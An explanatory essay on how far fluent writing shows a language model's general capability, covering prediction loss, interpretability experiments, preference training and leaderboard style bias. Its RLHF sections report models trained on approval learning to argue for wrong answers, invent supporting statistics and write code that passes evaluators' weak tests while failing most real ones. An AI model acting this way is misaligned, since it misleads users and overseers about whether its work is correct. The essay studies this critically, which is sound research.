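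The small models had an advantage in this comparison, because the openings were children's stories and GPT-2 was trained on web text. GPT-4's grades may also have been biased towards them, since it had helped write the stories they were trained on. Even so, the difference is clear in the completions. In one opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the 28-million-parameter model's completion, she says it is too bitter, and Tom apologises and finds her some bread and cheese. In the completion from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Tom replies that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter".

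These models are the clearest case of fluent text without general capability. They could not prepare a firm's accounts or even write about accounting, because nothing in their training covers it. A reader who saw only a children's story could not tell them from a much more capable system, but would see the difference at once after asking for a paragraph on tax. Fluency across many subjects is therefore better evidence of general capability than fluency in one, because it rules out models like these, though it does not rule out weak models that have learned from the web.

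### Staying consistent over a long text

Writing coherent text takes more than grammar. Mahowald and colleagues report that the brain's language network does not seem to track structure beyond a single clause. People follow a plot with a different network, which also responds to stories told without words. On this account, keeping a story consistent is part of functional competence.

Eldan and Li's small models show a similar split. A model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Models with few layers could write correct sentences but had difficulty staying with the story. On prompts that required keeping track of names and events, a one-layer model got every answer wrong, though it got some everyday facts right. When Jane introduced herself to Alice and Jack and asked their names, the model had Jack reply, "I'm Jane."

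Larger models have made similar mistakes. Mahowald and colleagues quote the output "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." In 2024 they considered it an open question whether a language model alone could reliably track a situation, even in a short text.

Today's chat models rarely slip like this within a few sentences, so the coherence of a short answer distinguishes them about as poorly as its grammar does. The coherence of a long text may still distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker model contradicts something it wrote earlier in one sentence out of 100, and a stronger model in one out of 1,000. If each sentence carries the same independent risk, the chances of a text without contradictions are:

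| Length of text | Weaker model | Stronger model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences | 95% | 99.5% | 1.05 |
| 50 sentences | 61% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 500 sentences | 0.7% | 61% | 92 |

A consistent text is almost no evidence that the stronger model wrote it if it has five sentences, but very strong evidence if it has 500. The real difference could be even larger, because a longer text has more earlier statements that a model could contradict.

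This is difficult to use for two reasons. First, someone has to read all 500 sentences closely enough to notice a contradiction, and Sarah Constantin's attention wandered within a few paragraphs of GPT-2's text. Second, the consistency may come from the system around the model. Mahowald and colleagues mention summarising a book chapter by chapter and then combining the summaries. A developer could similarly have a program keep notes on the plot and show them to the model before each new chapter, which would make the novel more consistent without changing the model.

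### Is the division too clean?

Eldan and Li give a good reason to doubt that a model can learn to write before it learns about the world. To finish the sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", a model must have learned that hungry people look for food. If Lily wants a cat or a dog and her mother refuses the dog, a sensible next sentence has to mention the cat, which takes a small step of logic. Writing text that makes sense therefore requires some knowledge and some reasoning.

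Other researchers make stronger claims. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that models learn to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words as they learn to produce language. Many had thought this ability was necessary before anyone could learn a language. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models show that strong powers of inference can arise from language alone, but adds that people may acquire theirs differently. Mahowald and colleagues themselves accept that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text.

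The inside of the models does not divide neatly either. Hanna and colleagues searched five language models for "circuits", small parts of a model that are each enough for one task. To test a candidate circuit for choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", for instance, they could replace the activity everywhere else in the model with the activity that "The key on the cabinet" produces there. If the model still chose "are", the circuit was enough to make that choice.

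Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for five formal and five functional tasks and found that the models separate the two kinds only partially. The formal circuits had little in common with the functional ones, but they also had little in common with each other, so there was no single language area like the one in the brain. However, when the researchers used the circuit for one task to perform another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits.

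Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects sharp divisions within language. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who placed grammar and vocabulary on a single scale of frequency. In this view, people call a pattern a rule when it applies to large classes of words and appears constantly, while rarer patterns are exceptions or facts about single words.

If models learn common patterns before rare ones, they should learn some things early. Verbs agree with their subjects in almost every sentence a model is trained on, and Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why models learn agreement from so little text. Most facts about kidney failure appear far less often. If frequency also affects when models learn about the world, a model would learn agreement first, then that hungry people look for food, which stories mention often, and later most facts about kidney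 failure.

Fluent text requires some knowledge of the world, but mostly the kind that comes up constantly and that even a tiny model can learn. In Eldan and Li's tests, a model with 2.5 million parameters had enough everyday knowledge to send a tired Alice "to bed". But when Lily's mother refused her a dog, the same model had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while a model with 33 million parameters had her ask her father for a cat.

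### How early models pass the threshold

"Threshold" is a fair description of grammar, because a model's grammar levels off while its other abilities are still growing. After that, grammar is no longer a measure of whether the model is improving.

Models learn to write grammatically before they learn to make sense, as GPT-2's grammatical nonsense shows. How much a model must learn to make sense depends on the subject, language and length of the text. It may write sensible children's stories long before it can write sensibly about medicine, or make sense in English long before it does in a language with little written text. For years, all the leading chat models have been able to write a few sensible paragraphs of English on a common subject. When nearly every system can write this well, good prose is little evidence of progress toward general AI, and short answers on common subjects are close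 to that case.

None of these experiments shows that a fluent model lacks the abilities that come later. The Pythia models were trained only to predict the next token, and that training produced both their grammar and their later gains on science questions and everyday problems.

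## Whether predicting text well takes more than imitation

The Pythia models' later gains on science questions are consistent with the idea that predicting text eventually requires knowing about what people write about. Some people accept this idea and think prediction alone could take a model a long way towards general capability. Others think a model can imitate human writing closely while understanding very little.

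### How to score a prediction

To score a model's predictions, researchers take a text the model did not write and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The prediction loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_N | x₁, …, x_(N−1))]

N is the number of tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after processing the first. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3. Here is the phrase "Ice cubes float", with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token:

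| Word | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| cubes | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| float | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The total is 15 bits, so the loss is 5 bits per word. Suppose a second model's English is just as good, but it has not learned whether ice floats or sinks. It splits the same 1/8 evenly between "float" and "sink", giving each 1/16. The word "float" then adds 4 bits to the total instead of 3, and the loss rises to about 5.3 bits per word. Both models gave the same probability to a verb of the right kind, so the extra bit comes from the fact about ice that the second model has not learned.

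Different models cut text into different tokens, so their losses per token can't be compared directly. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the total loss by the number of characters. "Ice cubes float" has 15 characters including spaces, so the two models score 1 bit and about 1.07 bits per character. Huang and colleagues call this measure compression because a program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the total loss and then recover it exactly.

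### What is left after grammar

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3, explains why prediction might require reasoning. A model learns the easy things first, and each further improvement has to come from something harder. Branwen gives rough figures:

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
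| Which words exist, and some punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a person | about 0.7 |

The last figure is uncertain. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and his estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

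Most of the fall in loss comes from learning spelling, common words and familiar combinations. Everything else a writer knows accounts for only the last bit or so. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that cannot connect the pronoun with the name has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Mistakes about whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, add even less to the average because they come up rarely. To avoid them, a model has to keep track of the story and learn what freezers do.

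A network could instead memorise the answers to addition problems, but Branwen thinks this works only for a while. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorising takes less space at first. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and about 810 billion for six-digit numbers. With enough examples, the general method takes less space than the list, and training should start to favour it.

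In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. The network soon got the sums it was training on right, but it didn't get the others right until much later in training. The researchers found that it had learned to turn the numbers into rotations around a circle and add those. The experiment shows that training can replace memorised answers with a general method. But the network only did addition, so the experiment doesn't show how often a language model finds such a method for the problems in its text.

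Branwen admits that the argument used to feel like a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to reason, but Branwen thought a real one might need more text than exists, or might use up its capacity on surface patterns and isolated facts before it learned to reason. Results changed Branwen's mind, above all those of GPT-3, which kept improving with size and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen also acknowledges not knowing which abilities a further fall in loss would bring.

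Another weakness of the comparison with people is that loss is an average, so a model could match a person's 0.7 by being much better at predicting names, quotations and stock phrases and much worse at reasoning.

### GPT-2 and a theory of language

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis judged GPT-3's grasp of the world poor, but Marcus's own theory of language made GPT-2 hard to dismiss. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that people use rules with variables, such as the rule that forms regular past tenses by adding "-ed" to any verb, even a newly invented one. Marcus compared 21 neural network models of the English past tense and found that the ones with machinery for such rules did best. He added that a network could contain this machinery even if its designers hadn't intended it.

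In 2019 he criticised GPT-2 and similar systems for lacking a direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. But GPT-2 nested clauses properly and inflected irregular verbs in all kinds of styles, which no program could do in 2001. Either it had learned something that functions like rules with variables, which undermines the 2019 criticism, or a system can write like that without them, which undermines the 2001 theory.

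Marcus has two possible replies. He can say that his criticism was about meaning, and that a model trained only on words has no contact with what they refer to. He can also point out that he wanted researchers to build knowledge of language into a network deliberately, which OpenAI had not done. GPT-2's output supports the first reply. It once generated a grammatical but false comparison, that a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla.

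GPT-2's prose is therefore good evidence of formal competence, but much weaker evidence of anything else. Under Marcus's theory, formal competence is a larger achievement than it might seem. Millière (2024) reaches a similar view through linguistics in *Language Models as Models of Language*. He reviews experiments suggesting that models can learn the layered structure of sentences from text alone. He considers the evidence tentative, but argues that linguists should use the models to test theories of how people acquire language.

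### A list of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates human conversation purely by looking up its replies. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a set time, such as an hour. The machine searches the list for one that begins the way the current conversation has begun, and prints the next line. It would pass for a person, but Block thought that all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers. If he is right, no conversation, however good, proves that the thing producing it is intelligent.

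Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. If only ten words make sense at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has a tiny fraction of the memory such a machine would need, yet it has to answer prompts that nobody has typed before, so it must be doing something more compact than looking up whole conversations.

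Block did not need the machine to be buildable, because he was asking whether good behaviour is enough, by definition, for intelligence. Someone who wants to know what a real system can do needs only evidence, and can rule out a complete list because it would be too large to store. A partial list is still possible. A model might store many passages and fill the gaps with simple patterns, which would work well on common subjects and badly on unusual ones.

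### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

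The following year, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its famous name, "stochastic parrots". They meant that language models stitch together pieces of their training text according to probability, without reference to its meaning.

The octopus story contains a claim about what the octopus can do and a claim about meaning. The claim about ability looks weaker now. An octopus that had intercepted only small talk couldn't help someone fend off a bear, but pretraining text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, and a current chat assistant can give sensible advice. The claim about meaning is harder to test. It is based on the fact that a model trained only on text connects the word "bear" with other words but never with an actual bear.

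But those connections carry a surprising amount of information. Millière describes Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013 that learns to represent each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". Nobody had programmed in anything about royalty or sex. The islander with the bear needs only a good answer, whether or not philosophers would count what such a system learns as meaning.

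### A board inside a model

If models only stitch together remembered pieces, researchers should find nothing inside them that represents the situation a text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for such a representation in 2022, using the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style model, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue a game with legal moves almost every time.

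The researchers then trained a separate program to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it succeeded. This did not prove that the model used the information, so they altered the activity to represent a different position, such as one in which a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the altered position. The model had learned something that works like a board because a board helps to predict the next move.

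This is good evidence that a text predictor can do more than copy. But it comes from Othello, which has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and where each move in a game depends on the position. Most sentences on the web depend much more loosely on the facts they describe.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Rambachan, Mullainathan and Peter Chang tested whether a model that learns to predict well also learns the law behind what it predicts. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next, even in systems that were not in its training data.

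A model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should easily be able to work out the force on a planet. After some further training on forces, this one did badly. The formula that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's law, and the researchers got a different formula from each set of solar systems. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else.

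Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Kepler's laws predict where Mars will be next month, but not the path of a cannonball or the tides, while Newton's law of gravitation covers all three. A system that predicts well in one area may similarly have learned something that stops working outside it.

Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on Othello tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. That fits both experiments. A model learns as much about the world as its predictions require, and it uses a shortcut where one is available. The Othello model learned most of the board because legal moves depend on most of it, whereas orbits have a regular shape, so a model could predict them without learning about gravity.

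Training on web text may push a model to learn the underlying physics more than training on a list of orbits does, because the same physics appears in engineering manuals, school exercises and accident reports, and no single shortcut works for all of them. This is Branwen's argument again, and the Othello and orbit experiments can't confirm it.

### Loss and test scores

Huang and colleagues directly tested the claim that better prediction brings more ability by measuring both in 31 publicly available models. They measured ability with 12 benchmarks (standard tests) covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. Their measure of prediction was each model's loss on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to be recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them.

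Models with lower loss had higher average scores. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line, and scores typically fell about 3 percentage points from that line. These were base models from many developers, so they had learned their abilities almost entirely from predicting text.

The relationship depended on which text was used to measure loss. Loss on web pages was a much poorer guide to mathematics scores than loss on mathematics papers, and loss on code was a poor guide to common sense. So even for models that predict text well, skill at predicting one kind of text is limited evidence of ability in another area. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series did better at mathematics than expected from their loss. Huang and colleagues left them out of that calculation because a check indicated that their pretraining data had probably included some of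 the test material.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, studied the same question for programming, using newer models. On the same kind of Python tests that Huang and colleagues used, they found no clear relationship between compression and test scores. They suspected that some models scored lower because of how their answers were formatted, and that others had similar exercises in their pretraining data. So they gave every model the same brief extra training in formatting answers, then tested it on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages.

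The relationship then reappeared, with a correlation of −0.956, but it was no longer a straight line. Each equal fall in loss multiplied the score by the same factor. With invented numbers, if a fall of 0.1 bits raises a score from 10 to 20, the next 0.1 bits raises it from 20 to 40. This is consistent with Branwen's view that the last fractions of a bit are worth the most, although no score can keep doubling past 100%. The study is a preprint, and Xuyang and colleagues concede that the fit is too loose to calculate a model's ability from its loss. The fit was even looser for single tasks, such as repairing code.

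Both groups compared models that differed in many ways at once. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and some trained for far longer than others. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss by being large or by training for longer.

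On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were harder: two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, one of each in English and one in Chinese. On these, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. (The figure of 2.2 applies to this text and this way of cutting it into tokens, so it is no guide to other models.)

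Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities "emergent" if they are present in larger models and absent from smaller ones. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. They also respond to critics who attributed the sudden appearance of these abilities to all-or-nothing scoring. When they measured the probability a model gave to the correct option in an exam question, improvement still began at about the same loss.

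Because scores stay flat until a threshold like this and then rise, a fluent model's failure at mathematics doesn't show that further training on text won't help. But the threshold also means that fluency can arrive well before the ability does. Twenty-eight of the models, with up to 6 billion parameters, were still more or less guessing on all four hard tests when their training ended. The largest of these had four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so it presumably wrote good English.

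### Equal loss and unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, show that two models can predict text equally well and still differ in ability. They used artificial text from simple made-up grammars and from an existing language model with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Because they knew exactly how the text had been produced, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models almost to that minimum, then measured how useful each was as a starting point for another task, such as classifying sentences.

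Models with nearly the same loss at predicting text differed in how well they did on another task. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and a model that kept training after its loss had stopped falling continued to improve on that task. Ordinarily trained models also did better than models of the same design that researchers had deliberately trained to predict just as well but transfer badly.

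Liu and colleagues tested a relative of Block's machine, a "look-up table" that predicted perfectly because it contained the exact probability of every possible missing word. An ordinary trained model provided a better starting point for the other task than these probabilities did. A system can therefore predict perfectly without having the most useful internal organisation, but ordinary training tends to produce something better than a table. They also found that the best models were those whose loss changed least after small changes to the weights.

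These results don't contradict those of Du and colleagues, whose models shared a design and training method and were still far from the lowest possible loss. In 2022 it was not feasible to get that close to the minimum on real text, so the effect may matter less for practical models. It still limits the case for prediction, because how a model came to predict well can matter too.

### What a single answer leaves out

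On balance, the measurements support Branwen's view. Base models that are better at predicting a certain kind of text are usually more capable in the same area, and the Othello experiment shows one way this can happen. But readers see a sample of a model's writing, not its loss, and writing text is easier than predicting it.

Researchers measure a language model's loss by having it predict text that people wrote, including the names, dates, quantities and conclusions. If the text says "The two countries signed the treaty in 1648", a model that has not learned the year will give "1648" a low probability, which raises its loss. When the same model generates text, it can leave out the date and write that the two countries signed the treaty after long negotiations, which reads well. It can also write 1658, and most readers will not notice the error.

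The words that carry facts are also too few to move the average much. Suppose a passage of 1,000 characters has five such words, and a knowledgeable model gives each of them a probability of 1/2 while an ignorant one gives it 1/32. The ignorant model's loss is then 4 bits higher on each word, or 20 bits in all, which is 0.02 bits per character. Researchers need a lot of text to detect a difference that small. Huang and colleagues found that the link between loss and scores on knowledge and common sense grew stronger as they measured loss on more text, up to about 3 million characters. That is the length of more than 1,600 chat answers of 300 words each, and somebody reading them would still not see the probabilities.

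Even researchers can't use this measure on a finished chat assistant. Huang and colleagues left such models out because post-training teaches a model to answer questions, after which it no longer predicts ordinary text as a base model does. Its loss on web pages is then no longer a fair test of its abilities, just when its developers have begun to work on how its answers sound.

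## When models are trained to sound good

Developers shape how a chat model sounds largely by training it on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This makes the model more useful, because people prefer answers that address their question. But the training also rewards answers that only look right, unless the raters can tell the difference.

### From choices to scores

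First, the chat model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

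A common way to link choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, A wins 73% of the time.

Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened. Answer A gives "probably in the 1880s", which is right. Answer B gives an exact date and the engineer's name, both wrong. Out of 100 raters, 30 look it up and choose A, and the other 70 choose B because it sounds better informed. The reward model then learns to score B about 0.85 higher than A, and training makes answers like B more likely.

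An answer that was both right and exact would do better still. Against B, it would be preferred by the 30 raters who check and about half of the other 70, or 65 out of 100. Preference training therefore favours accuracy when the model knows the date, but when it doesn't, sounding certain is the easiest way to a higher score.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. Raters' approval may be a fair guide to accuracy before anyone trains a model to win that approval. Training then favours anything that raises approval, including habits unrelated to accuracy. The reward model adds further errors because it only approximates the raters' judgments.

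### What raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much raters' overall scores depend on factual accuracy in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for quality, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

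In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

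Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that raters reward an assertive tone, since good answers may come across as more assertive. The result for cautious answers is stronger evidence of bias, because raters got the direction of the difference wrong.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups claimed that small, freely available models could nearly match ChatGPT after cheap training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but it shows how poorly a model's style can reflect its ability.

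Researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The models had learned the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained one 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model organized its answer as ChatGPT had, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

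The models did not improve on tests of knowledge, programming or problem solving. These are their scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Extra training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

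Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to a mismatch between conversational training and this kind of test, so the models may not have forgotten anything. The last row shows that copying a stronger model's answers can improve results on the task those answers cover. But the broad training made the models seem like ChatGPT without giving them its general ability.

The ratings did reflect ability to some extent, though. Larger base models got higher ratings and also did better on the tests, whereas training on more ChatGPT conversations soon stopped improving the ratings.

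Using an AI system as the judge does not solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models followed the same trends as human ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later study of AI judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

### More convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In a reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

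After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, including far more of the wrong ones, but the models were correct hardly more often. The last two columns of the table give the corresponding likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly approval indicates that an answer was correct. They assume that evaluators approved every correct answer, so the real ratios were probably lower.

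| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Highest possible ratio, before | Highest possible ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Much of the change in the reading task was that the model argued more coherently. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics that were not in the text.

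Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model received none of the story at all. With no way to learn which answers were right, the model could only learn to be persuasive.

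Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

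*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers have to shorten texts, and that people with little time cannot check long documents either.

The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference training, but comparing its two versions is informative. In the repeated version, the reward still came from general human preferences, and it raised accuracy once the model could find the answer and the reward model could compare it with the story. The programming result is more reliable. The program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

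### Taking style out of a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known public ranking of models by human preference. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It gives length and formatting scores of their own, which count towards the result of each vote alongside the two models' scores:

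log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + (style weights × style differences)

The style differences cover length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation for length starts by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their total, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The program estimates the models' scores and the style weights together from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, that advantage is counted in the weight for length instead of the models' scores.

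Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. Between two equally good models, one unit of extra length on the rescaled measure would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That is a small advantage in a single vote, but many models were so close together that it moved them several places:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
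|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 mini tied for sixth place across all prompts before the correction, but were 14 places apart after it. The top model stayed first, so its rank did not depend on these features.

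Correcting for length can go too far and discount some real quality, because a step-by-step explanation is longer and may also be right more often. LMSYS acknowledged this and called for randomised trials.

Adjusting for length and layout can also miss other aspects of style. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though those percentages may also reflect differences in the answers' content.

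### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The programmer Simon Willison reported that ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that Meta had credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. Meta had some defence, because the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental" and no rule specifically prohibited customised versions (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

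The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version of Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth under style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone explains some of the rest, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena corrected for tone and emoji. That version may also have given better answers in some conversations. Anyone who judged the released model by the second-place ranking overrated it.

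Arena has since changed how it ranks models. Style control is now part of its standard method, according to Arena's *FAQ*. As of April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections in May 2026, both for votes collected in a new way. One corrects for users' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the earlier answers in a conversation.

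In June 2026 the site also began ranking AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files. Measures of behaviour can mislead too. Until the end of September, one counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well.

### Training on answers that a program can check

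Some post-training does not depend on raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a math problem or coding task. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests, so a confident tone does not make up for a wrong answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained their models with the same method but rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Post-training accounts for a growing share of recent gains, and it can improve a model's accuracy as well as its style.

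However, the check has to be thorough. In the main programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because the students who judged the programs also relied on a few simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its failure was easier to spot. A model trained with a weak automatic check can therefore learn to look competent, as can a model trained on the ratings of hurried people.

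There is also no simple automatic check for a good history essay or sound advice about a job, so developers still depend on people's judgement. A model's progress in mathematics does not show how much its essays have improved.

### When to discount a gain

A gain in apparent quality is weaker evidence of progress when the people judging the model could not check the content, and weaker still when the developers had trained the model to win that kind of judgement. Both conditions held in many conversations with the experimental Llama 4. Spot checks by the developers help little, because subtle errors can mislead them too.

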